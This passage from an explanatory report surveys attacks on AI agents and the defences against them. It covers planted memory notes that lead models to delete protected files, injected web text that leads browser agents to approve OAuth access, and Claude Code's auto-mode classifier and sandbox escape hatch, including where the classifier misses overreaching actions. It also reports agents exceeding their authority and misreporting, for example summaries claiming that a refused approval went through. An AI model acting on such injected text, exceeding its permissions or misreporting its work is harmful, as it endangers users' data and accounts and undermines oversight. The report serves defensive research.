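A smaller test came closer to an override as this report defines it. The developer had again restricted the agent to read-only access, the user asked for a deletion, and only the note in the agent's memory varied. When the note claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models called the tool in 53 of 150 trials. GPT-4.1-mini did so in all 50 of its trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none. The models never called the tool when a note of the same length gave a practical reason for the deletion, or when there was no note.

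### Why the rates range from 1 to 100 percent

Leong's other tests produced very different rates, and the conditions differed too.

| Planted notes | Deletion prohibited? | Models | Trials | Rate of deletion calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed note | No | 45 | At least 150 per model | 40–100% on vulnerable models |
| 50 varied notes | No | 29 | 14,294 | 1.2%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on scoring |
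| 50 notes by GPT-5.1 | Yes | 15 | 7,500 | 1.76% |
| 50 notes by Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 34 | 17,000 | 3.68% |

The fixed note led GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to call the tool in all 150 of their trials. When the note made no claim of authority, GPT-5.1 still called the tool in 36 percent of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 62 percent. The developer's instructions did not prohibit deletion in this test. In a related test with similarly loose instructions, all ten models deleted files at least some of the time when a colleague who claimed no authority casually asked them to and said the files were old. These high rates therefore partly reflect a tendency to act on any unchecked note.

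For some models, the wording of a note mattered as much as the rules. The fixed note worked on o4-mini in 96 percent of trials when deletion was allowed and 40.5 percent when it was prohibited, but new notes never worked under either rule. Claude models never obeyed the explicit claims of authority in more than 2,400 trials, but a differently constructed attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 69.3 percent of trials. A model's resistance to one set of notes is therefore weak evidence that it would resist another.

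The three rates for the 50 varied notes come from scoring the same trials under different rules. Leong's original rule counted a deletion call only if it named the protected folder. Many models instead made calls to delete its parent folder, which would have destroyed the protected files too, but the rule scored those trials as safe. Counting them raises the average from 1.2 to 12.9 percent. The 20.2 percent figure counts every deletion call, including those for unrelated folders. Leong chose the middle rule after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for caution, but the rule matches what the note in memory was meant to protect. The first version of the paper reported only the lowest figure, and Leong has withdrawn that interpretation.

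The average also depends on which models are tested. Two small models that weren't in the main test, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made 621 of the 626 calls behind the 3.68 percent figure. On the 15 models from the main test, the notes written by Claude worked only five times in 7,500 trials.

The order of messages also had an effect. The main test ended with the contents of memory, with no user message after them. When Leong added a final user message and made related changes to the format, the rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 28.8 to 5.2 percent, while the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 19.2 to 54.8 percent. A preview of Gemini 3 Flash made no deletions in the original format even when it had permission, so its zero rate there is not evidence that it resists attack.

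An obvious defense is to ask the model to examine a note before acting on it. In one test, eight of ten models deleted files without this instruction. Adding it stopped deletions entirely in five of the eight, but GPT-4.1-mini still deleted files in all 150 trials. Leong first reported that this model recognized the forgery and obeyed anyway, but that was a scoring error. The scoring searched for words such as "fabricated," so it counted responses that found no sign of fabrication. When the request was worded differently, the model deleted files in only six of 150 trials. A developer would have to test such an instruction on each model, and probably again after every update.

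### A check outside the model

Leong also built a monitor that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. It rejects any memory note without a valid signature before the model can read it, and checks each deletion against a token, a signed permission that specifies which files the agent may delete. The monitor rejected all 750 notes that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. In the other 600 trials, the agents tried 83 times to delete files outside a token's scope, sometimes through links that disguised a file's location, but every attempt failed.

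Leong acknowledges that these results are less impressive than they sound. A signature check gives the same answer every time, so the trials confirmed that the program worked as designed but did not measure how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one programming error, which Leong fixed.

The monitor can't determine whether anyone wanted a particular deletion. In 42 trials, the request came from a party that already held a valid token, and in 31 of those the agent deleted files the token covered. Dwyer's deployment would have had the same problem. Dwyer had given the agent the means to publish articles, so a token for publishing would have covered the draft with the typos.

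### What a role label can carry

Labels do reach the model. Leong trained probes on four models whose internals can be inspected, and the probes identified the marked source of a passage with at least 97.5 percent accuracy. This is compatible with the finding by Ye and colleagues that labels barely separate user text from tool output, because Leong's probes could have relied on the formatting alone, and they succeeded at the earliest stage of processing, before the model had done much with the text. A stricter test of whether two of the models represented the source separately from the wording was inconclusive because it failed its first check.

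Harnesses also have too few labels for the kinds of text they handle. A developer examined 88 saved Claude Code conversations and found that 86.7 percent of the 17,305 entries under the user's label were not plausibly typed by a person (*role='user' is mostly not human-typed*, 2026). Most were tool results or saved instructions that Claude Code had inserted. This is one person's history, and the saved format may differ from what the model receives, but it shows that the label alone doesn't establish that a person typed the text. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more text under the user's label when it decided to keep material that an add-on attaches to a prompt in the user's turn instead of sending it as a system message.

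A label giving a message's origin is more useful to the harness than to the model. If the harness records the origin of each message when it arrives, and no client or session can alter that record, ordinary code can refuse to count a webhook or another agent's message as approval. The June repairs to Claude Code work partly this way. But such a record can't stop a model from inventing a reply from the user and acting on it with a command that needs no approval. To prevent that, the harness has to hold the command until the user answers through a control that the model's text can't operate.

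## Browser agents that press the approval button

An approval button on a web page can't stop an agent that operates the browser. A browser agent can read pages, open links, type and click. Many of these agents work in the user's own browser, where the user is already signed in to email, shops and company accounts, so the agent can press approval buttons on those sites that are meant for the user.

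### What a click in a signed-in session proves

On a consent screen, an account holder decides whether another company's application may use the account. Many consent screens follow OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. The printing service sends her browser to a server that the photo site trusts, where she proves her identity and approves or refuses the request. If she approves, the printing service gets a token, a credential that limits what the service can fetch and for how long.

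The server therefore has to establish who the user is and whether they agree. The standard leaves the identity check to the server, which can rely on a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser stores at login and sends with every later request. If a click on the approval button arrives with a valid cookie, the server usually treats it as the account holder's agreement, which is reasonable as long as only the account holder can operate the browser.

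OAuth's designers knew that attackers would try to fake a user's approval. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the user's browser send an approval, along with the user's session cookie, without the user's involvement. Sites typically prevent this by accepting only requests from their own form. In clickjacking, an attacker makes the real consent page invisible and lines up its button with a harmless-looking one, so a user who tries to click the harmless button presses the real one. Sites prevent this by blocking other pages from embedding the consent page. The OAuth standard requires servers to ensure that no malicious application gets access without the owner's "awareness and explicit consent".

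Neither defense stops a browser agent, because the agent opens the real consent page and submits its form, and the browser attaches the account holder's cookie. The server receives the same request that the account holder would have sent. An attacker with a malicious application previously had to lure a signed-in person into approving it, which is known as consent phishing, but may now only need to influence what the agent reads.

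A US appeals court has also attributed an agent's actions to its user. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that customers themselves accessed Amazon's computers when they sent Perplexity's browser agent to shop there, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The ruling came at a preliminary stage, covers only anti-hacking statutes and doesn't address consent screens.

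### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes the incident with some inessential details changed. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own folder, so the company gave it permission to write there. The same folder held the company's billing records.

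Customers could also name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system opened it because the compiler had permission, and the debugging information replaced the billing records.

The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's folder, because customers had good reasons to save files elsewhere. It also couldn't refuse every file in its own folder, because some people had legitimate access to that folder. A rule protecting the billing file by name would have missed other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to extend it for each new one, as OpenClaw's developers later had to do with their denylist.

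Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's permissions and its own, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a single item that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have none for that file to hand over.

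A browser agent can make the same mistake as the compiler. The user's session gives the agent authority over an account, but a web page can determine which application the agent approves.

### An approval nobody requested

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested how easily this happens. The agents used the open-source framework browser-use with either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A test server simulated every website and treated each request as coming from the signed-in user. It recorded every approval that went through, so the results didn't depend on what the agents reported.

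The experiment covered two kinds of authorization. In the first, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data, and the unrequested action was approving an outside application's access to the billing account. In the second, the user asked the agent to finish any setup tasks listed in a guide, and the action was registering a webhook address where the service would send the account's future billing events. The user had delegated the setup but hadn't chosen where the data should go.

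In all 73 runs without a defense, text on a page prompted the agent to act, and the action went through. Of these actions, 53 were approvals and 20 were webhook registrations. When harmless text replaced the prompting text, the agents did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs. The comparison is cleaner for the webhook runs because the harmless guide still linked to the settings page, while the harmless summary page did not link to the consent screen.

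The wording of the consent screen did not deter the agents. In all 53 approvals, the screen showed the requested permission as a code containing the word "privileged". In ten, it also included an instruction to review the details before approving.

The 100 percent rate applies to one text for each kind of authorization, and other models and texts gave lower rates. On a different version of the pages, the older GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 10. A less prominent text reduced those counts to 0 for GPT-5.4 and 4 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

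### One rule in two places

A rule that only the user's task can authorize access would have prevented these approvals. In some of Hossen's test runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 received instructions to follow this rule and not to trust text on web pages. In others, the model got no such instructions and the service enforced the rule.

The service's check uses a list of what the task authorizes, which the server receives before the agent opens any page. Each entry names either an application and an account or a webhook address. The server completes a request only if it matches an entry. A task that asks for a summary authorizes nothing, so its list is empty.

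The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the consent screen, with ten runs for each figure.

| Safeguard | Unrequested approvals completed, neutral pages | Unrequested approvals completed, labeled pages | Requested approvals completed, neutral pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Check at the service | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The drop from ten to seven on neutral pages could be chance, so the instruction may not have helped there. It seemed to work much better on the labeled pages, a separate version with telltale signs in which web addresses named each party's role, the code marked the planted text as untrusted, and the consent screen used standard OAuth terms. If the instruction worked equally well on both versions, a gap as large as seven to one would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

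It isn't clear which signs made the difference. An attacker won't mark planted text as untrusted, so the labeled pages probably make the instruction look more effective than it would be in a real attack. But real consent screens often use the standard terms, which the neutral pages avoided, so the neutral pages may be somewhat harder than real ones.

Across both models and both kinds of authorization, the service's check rejected the request in all 70 runs with planted text. The agents were misled just as often as before, and many tried again after a refusal, sending 103 requests in total. In a separate set of 73 runs where the user's task named the action, the check allowed it in all of them.

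Like the results of Leong's signature check, the 70 rejections mainly confirm that the program worked, since a comparison with an empty list has to reject everything. The 73 authorized runs are needed to show that the check didn't block every request. Together, they show that the service can enforce the rule even when the model has been completely misled.

The check makes delegation less convenient. A task such as "finish the setup in the guide" doesn't authorize any webhook address, even if the one in the guide is correct, so the user has to find the address and restate the task to include it. Hossen didn't measure how often this would happen, but people often delegate setup work to avoid looking up such details.

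### When the task and the page name different accounts

In another test, the user did ask the agent to approve an application, Billing Export Helper, for the account Billing Workspace Archive. The consent screen named the same application but requested access to a different account, Billing Workspace.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all 5 runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 submitted nothing in 8 runs and wrote in its answers that the account on the screen didn't match the one in the task.

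A check that compared only the application's name would have let all five of Claude's approvals through. To bind an approval to one exact action, the service has to compare every detail that the requesting party can vary. Hossen's check doesn't compare the requested scope with the user's task, only with the server's own record of the request. The scope determines what the application may do with the account. An OAuth application chooses the scope it asks for, so Hossen notes that a real version of the check would have to include it.

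GPT-5.5's result shows that a model can make this comparison correctly, but GPT-5.5 also approved access in all 8 undefended runs where the user had asked only for a summary. Models may detect two conflicting names more easily than they detect that nobody asked for an approval, though groups of eight runs are too small to settle this.

### When the agent's summary passes on the request

In 49 of the 53 consent runs that the service blocked, the agent still told the user in its final summary to approve the access as a next step. In two more, it said the access had been approved, although the service had refused it. The agent never pointed out in its summaries that the approval was unrelated to the user's task.

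A user who follows this advice opens the consent screen and presses the button. Because the click comes from the account holder, a check that covers only agents' requests doesn't stop it. The summary works like a phishing email, and it may be more convincing because it comes from the user's own assistant. Hossen didn't test whether people would follow the advice.

The wording of the refusal probably contributed. The consent server reported only that the review could not be completed, which sounds like an unfinished step. The webhook server reported that the address could not be added, and every summary in those runs correctly told the user that the registration had failed. Hossen recommends that the service's decision reach the user directly, and that companies assume an agent's summary may contain text from a web page. The notice would be more useful if it also explained that the user hadn't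 asked for this access in the task.

### What the service would need to know

The experiment was small, with 5 to 10 completed runs for each combination of model, page and safeguard, all on one test site. The site had no login and no later identity check. Some real services ask users to prove their identity again before a sensitive approval, which might stop an agent without the password or a second device.

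The program that turned tasks into lists recognized only two fixed sentence forms and treated any other wording as authorizing nothing. Real users phrase requests in many ways. A program that interprets them will sometimes omit an action the user wanted or include one the user didn't, and the service will enforce the mistaken list.

A service also has to identify when an agent is operating the session and receive, through a channel that web pages can't write to, a list of what the user's task authorized. Hossen's server received this information directly. A company that runs its own agents on its own applications could do the same, because it controls both. An outside service would need an agreed way to receive the list, perhaps as a signed approval.

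The check also protects only the pages where a service installs it. If another page can grant the same access without a check, an attacker can direct the agent there. A webhook registration is easier to protect than a consent screen, because the request contains the full address and the user's browser could compare it with the task before sending the request. Some of the details behind a consent screen exist only in the service's records.

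### What browser makers do now

Browser makers have mostly put their checks in the browser, where they don't depend on each website's cooperation. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers the case in Hossen's experiment by listing "granting authorizations" among the actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode.

The guide is less clear about the mode that skips all approvals. In that mode, according to Anthropic, Claude doesn't pause to ask for approval and nothing checks its actions automatically. The claim that nothing checks them is too broad if the harness still enforces the rule. If only the model enforces it, planted text might cause the model to ignore it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the side panel defaults to a different mode, in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when one needs approval.

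Any safeguard has to recognize when a button grants access. Hossen's neutral consent screen used the term "access review" instead of the usual vocabulary, and a real service might also word its screen unusually. The browser's own confirmation also needs a trusted path that the agent can't reach.

Google has added a second model to Chrome's agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that this model compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a page can't plant text directly in its input. The review resembles Hossen's check but relies on a model's judgment instead of an exact comparison, so it can handle freely worded tasks but can also misjudge them.

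Chrome also lets the agent act only on sites relevant to the task. In Hossen's consent runs, the agent read a page on one site and approved access on another, so this limit might have stopped it before it reached the button. The limit would help less if the task already involved the service whose consent screen the agent opened. Parker gives no success rates for either protection.

Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, whereas *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) states that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action, such as finalizing a contract or sending a mass email. Neither post mentions granting an application access to an account. Chrome's history marks pages that the agent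 opened in the background, which could help a user trace an unexpected approval.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a mode that requires the user to watch the agent on certain sites. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* also describes a logged-out mode for the Atlas browser, in which the agent doesn't use existing cookies. Without the user's session, the agent can't use the user's authority, and a consent screen should require a login before the agent can approve anything. This mode doesn't work for tasks inside an account, but it is enough for tasks such as summarizing a public page.

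## Claude Code auto mode: an approver that does not read the agent's words

Chrome's second model reviews the agent's actions without seeing unfiltered web pages. Claude Code's auto mode withholds more from its reviewing model, which sees what the user typed and what the agent is trying to do, but not the material the agent has read or anything the agent has written to explain itself. The mode launched on March 24, 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published that day.

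### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked its user before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published a day after auto mode launched, reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a post from May, reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's release. People paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. By August the approval rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

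As with Vista's prompts, a high approval rate proves little, because most of the commands are harmless. Other figures from August are more informative. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3 percent of its permission requests, though some probably rejected a plan because they preferred another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts, and 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

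Anthropic therefore aims auto mode mainly at people who would otherwise skip the prompts. It concedes that the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Which actions reach the reviewer

The March design has three tiers. The first covers tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, and actions that the user's own rules allow, all of which run without review. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any allow rule it recognizes as broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the riskiest commands would run without review. Anthropic admits its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

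The second tier covers edits to files in the project folder. These edits also skip review, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. That reasoning fails for files that take effect as soon as they are saved, as the Copilot case showed. Anthropic now sends edits to protected paths, including Claude Code's own settings, to the reviewer.

Everything else falls into the third tier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and the launch of subagents, which are agents that take over part of the task. A model called the classifier decides whether to allow or block each of these actions. When auto mode launched, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

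The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is told to block when in doubt and gives a one-word answer. If it allows the action, the action runs; otherwise, the classifier gets the same input again and is told to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the second, which is slower and takes more compute.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Without a limit, the agent could keep trying until the reviewer mistakenly let an attempt through. Anthropic measured a 17 percent miss rate on real cases. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43 percent of the time. Attempts at the same action aren't independent,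 so this is only a rough guide.

### What the classifier doesn't see

Claude Code removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent can't argue for its own actions. The agent might otherwise claim, for example, that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that it definitely owned what it was trying to delete.

Auto mode removes tool results from the classifier's input because injected text usually arrives in them. Suppose a file instructs the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address. The classifier never reads the file, but it sees an attempt to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention, which is enough reason to block the command. The separation is incomplete because the agent writes the commands the classifier reads and can include names and other text of its choosing.

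Without tool results, the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named on a shared computing cluster, the classifier can't distinguish an identifier the agent looked up from one it made up. In an incident at Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier blocks such an action because the agent, not the user, picked the target. This is safe but will sometimes stop an agent that picked correctly.

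Anthropic has since restored some of this information by having Claude Code collect it. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. Before the agent publishes code, Claude Code also passes on whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

In tests, when Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier caught fewer overreaching actions, possibly because the longer record gave the agent's account more influence. With only the agent's tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly requested, because it needs the user's messages to recognize consent.

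A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an injection. The warning gives the agent a chance to ignore the planted text but doesn't prevent the agent from following it.

### What counts as consent

The classifier treats an action as authorized only if the user asked for it. A request to clean up branches, the parallel versions of a project, doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. The classifier also treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

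Anthropic ranks the classifier's rules by precedence. A "hard deny" blocks an action whatever the user has said. A "soft deny" blocks an action unless a listed exception covers it or the user has explicitly asked for it. Soft denies cover actions such as releasing software to live systems and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history.

To lift a soft deny, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. The approval covers one action unless the user says it should continue to apply.

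A user's chat message can therefore work as an override, as it did for the online shop's first monitor. Unlike that monitor, the classifier requires more than a keyword and is designed to ignore the agent's messages. Each approval also covers only a particular action, although a model has to judge whether the action matches.

Users can restrict the agent in the same way. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until that person lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes the reason for it has passed. But Claude Code doesn't save the restriction as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises adding a deny rule if the restriction must stay in force.

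By August 2026, Anthropic had made sending code or secrets to outside parties a hard deny. No message can lift it, so a user who wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own hard denies. In Anthropic's October documentation, the rule against getting around auto mode is only a soft deny, which an explicit request from the user can lift.

An exercise in February 2026, before auto mode launched, shows why some actions need a hard deny. An Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to run that looked like routine instructions but also told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Checks based on the user's intent could not catch this because the instruction came from the user. A hard deny doesn't depend on intent, so it could stop the same request if the classifier recognizes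 what the command does. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access are reliable against such requests.

### Text that arrives as the user's

If the user's words can lift a block, so can text wrongly attributed to the user, such as the webhooks that Claude Code mislabeled until June. The false replies that Dwyer reported would be less dangerous in auto mode if the model wrote them in its own turn, because Claude Code would strip them out with the rest of the model's prose. If the harness labeled them as the user's, the classifier could mistake them for consent.

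Mislabeled text can also cause false alarms. *Permission for this action was denied* (claudehowto, 2026) describes a user's bug report about long sessions. While condensing the conversation, Claude Code had inserted an instruction not to call any tools. According to the report, the classifier treated this as a user restriction and then refused legitimate actions.

The classifier also reads the project's instruction file, so a ban written there affects both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic doesn't let a project's settings files change the classifier's rules, because a downloaded project could then include its own exceptions. But the instruction file may also come from a downloaded project. An instruction file in the project's main folder isn't on Anthropic's list of protected paths, so the agent can apparently edit it without review. It isn't clear whether the classifier would treat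 a permission written there as the user's consent.

Each subagent has its own conversation, in which the main agent's instruction by design takes the place of the user's message. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy up some old branches, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete eight named branches from a shared server. A classifier that saw only the subagent's conversation would find what appears to be the user's specific request to delete those eight branches.

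Claude Code therefore runs the classifier before the subagent starts, when the classifier can still recognize the instruction as the main agent's choice, compare it with what the user wrote, and refuse the delegation. The classifier then reviews the subagent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work again in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. This last check can only attach a warning to the subagent's report.

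The check at delegation is the most important of these. If the classifier wrongly decides that the user authorized the task, its later reviews start from an instruction that looks like the user's own. Claude Code has since extended the review to messages that agents send one another.

An agent might also produce real user input by typing into the terminal window where Claude Code is running. The classifier has a rule against this, and Anthropic treats such typing as the agent trying to change its own permissions. Unlike the secure desktop in Windows, this rule works only if the classifier recognizes the command.

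### What the classifier missed

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first was a sample of ordinary tool calls by its employees. The second contained real overreaching actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| Test | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
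|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable. Without it, the classifier would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions instead of about 40. But the second stage also accounts for more than half of the misses among the real overreaching actions, because it allowed some that the first stage had correctly flagged. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

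In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but each version's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

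Removing the agent's prose stops the agent from inventing consent, but the classifier can still read too much into the user's actual words. The later requirement to name the action and its dangerous detail addresses this mistake, but Anthropic hasn't published a new miss rate for real overreaching actions.

### Testers who approved dangerous commands

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August 14, 2026, and later extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans. To support the August change, it published a study it had commissioned to compare the classifier with people.

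Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. It would have allowed only six that testers stopped, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands.

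The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

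The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers whose own files were at risk might have read the prompts more carefully. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the study.

The commands were also unusually easy for the classifier to judge, because they were clearly dangerous and the testers presumably hadn't asked for anything like them. Most of the misses in March involved a request that partly covered the action, so the 89 percent figure doesn't show that Anthropic has fixed the problem with consent.

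Even with these weaknesses, a gap this large probably reflects a real difference. The agent could not press the testers' approval button, so it was the kind of override that the earlier cases support. But it gave little protection, because the testers pressed it for 86 percent of the dangerous commands. The classifier is less independent of the agent than a person is, since it's a similar model and reads commands that the agent wrote, but in this study its consistent scrutiny mattered more than its lower independence.

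Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own modes, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing less risky work.

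### Tests with deliberate attacks

The tester study involved no attacker trying to deceive the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested that case by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mostly by giving it more information about the user's environment. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the attacks Apollo had shared and a second set it had withheld. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

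Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection in an evaluation that also covered OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is only limited evidence that auto mode works, because even when Claude Code ran without safeguards, an average of only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, not against auto mode.

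Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?* describes a public demonstration from August 26 in which Claude Code, asked to summarize a website, ran an attacker's program in auto mode.

### Leaving the sandbox

Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary, and says isolation still adds protection when an agent runs unattended. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which is off by default, provides some isolation. According to Anthropic's May post, the sandbox also reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, which should help with approval fatigue.

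Some programs don't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic included what its *Sandboxing* calls an "intentional escape hatch". When a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, the agent can ask to run it again outside. Claude Code puts this request through its usual permission checks, whereas the shop's first monitor treated a request as permission. The result of the checks depends on the mode.

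In manual mode, the user sees a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed, according to Anthropic. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the command. In the mode that skips prompts, nobody reviews it, so the agent can normally leave the sandbox by itself. In other modes, a saved rule that allows a command also lets it run outside the sandbox without a prompt, though the user may have been thinking only of sandboxed use. Users can prevent this by adding a rule that requires a prompt for every request to run a command outside the sandbox.

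Anthropic acknowledged the weakness of this design in May. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command, and "a persuasive injected prompt or a fatigued approval click" can lead it to make an exception. The sandbox's protection therefore depends on whoever approves the exceptions.

Users and administrators can remove the exit, and Claude Code then ignores the agent's requests to use it. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could restore the exit even if the user had removed it, much as a project file could turn off Copilot's confirmations. If an administrator removes the exit, Claude Code also ignores project settings that would loosen the sandbox in other ways.

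Some commands can still run unsandboxed after that. Users or administrators can exempt particular programs. If an exempt program runs a file in the project folder, the agent can write that file first and then have the program run it with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but administrators can make Claude Code quit instead.

Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, originally had no such exit. The whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and nothing outside had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic chose this design because it didn't expect office workers to be able to judge shell commands. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic later moved the agent out of the virtual machine.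 The code that the agent runs stays inside, where the virtual machine still limits its access to files and the network.

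## Codex auto-review: an override picked from a list of refused actions

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex, called auto-review, in April 2026, a month after Claude Code's auto mode. Codex's sandbox already limits what the agent can do, so auto-review handles only requests to go beyond those limits. If it refuses one, the user can pick that action from a list and have Codex try it once more.

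### A second agent answers the request

Before auto-review, Codex users could either approve each action outside the sandbox or turn on full access, which removed the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how people at OpenAI avoided the approval prompts. A sizable minority had a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything because the agent can write the Python program itself. One settings file permanently allowed a command that started another Codex session with its safeguards off.

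According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent still works in the sandbox and has to ask before crossing its boundary, for example to run a command outside the sandbox, reach a blocked web address or edit a file outside the permitted folders. Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent that only decides whether the action should run. If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex tells the first agent to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user.

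Trębacz and colleagues separate the two roles because the main agent is optimized to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Turning on auto-review changes only who answers approval requests, and doesn't open the network or make protected folders writable.

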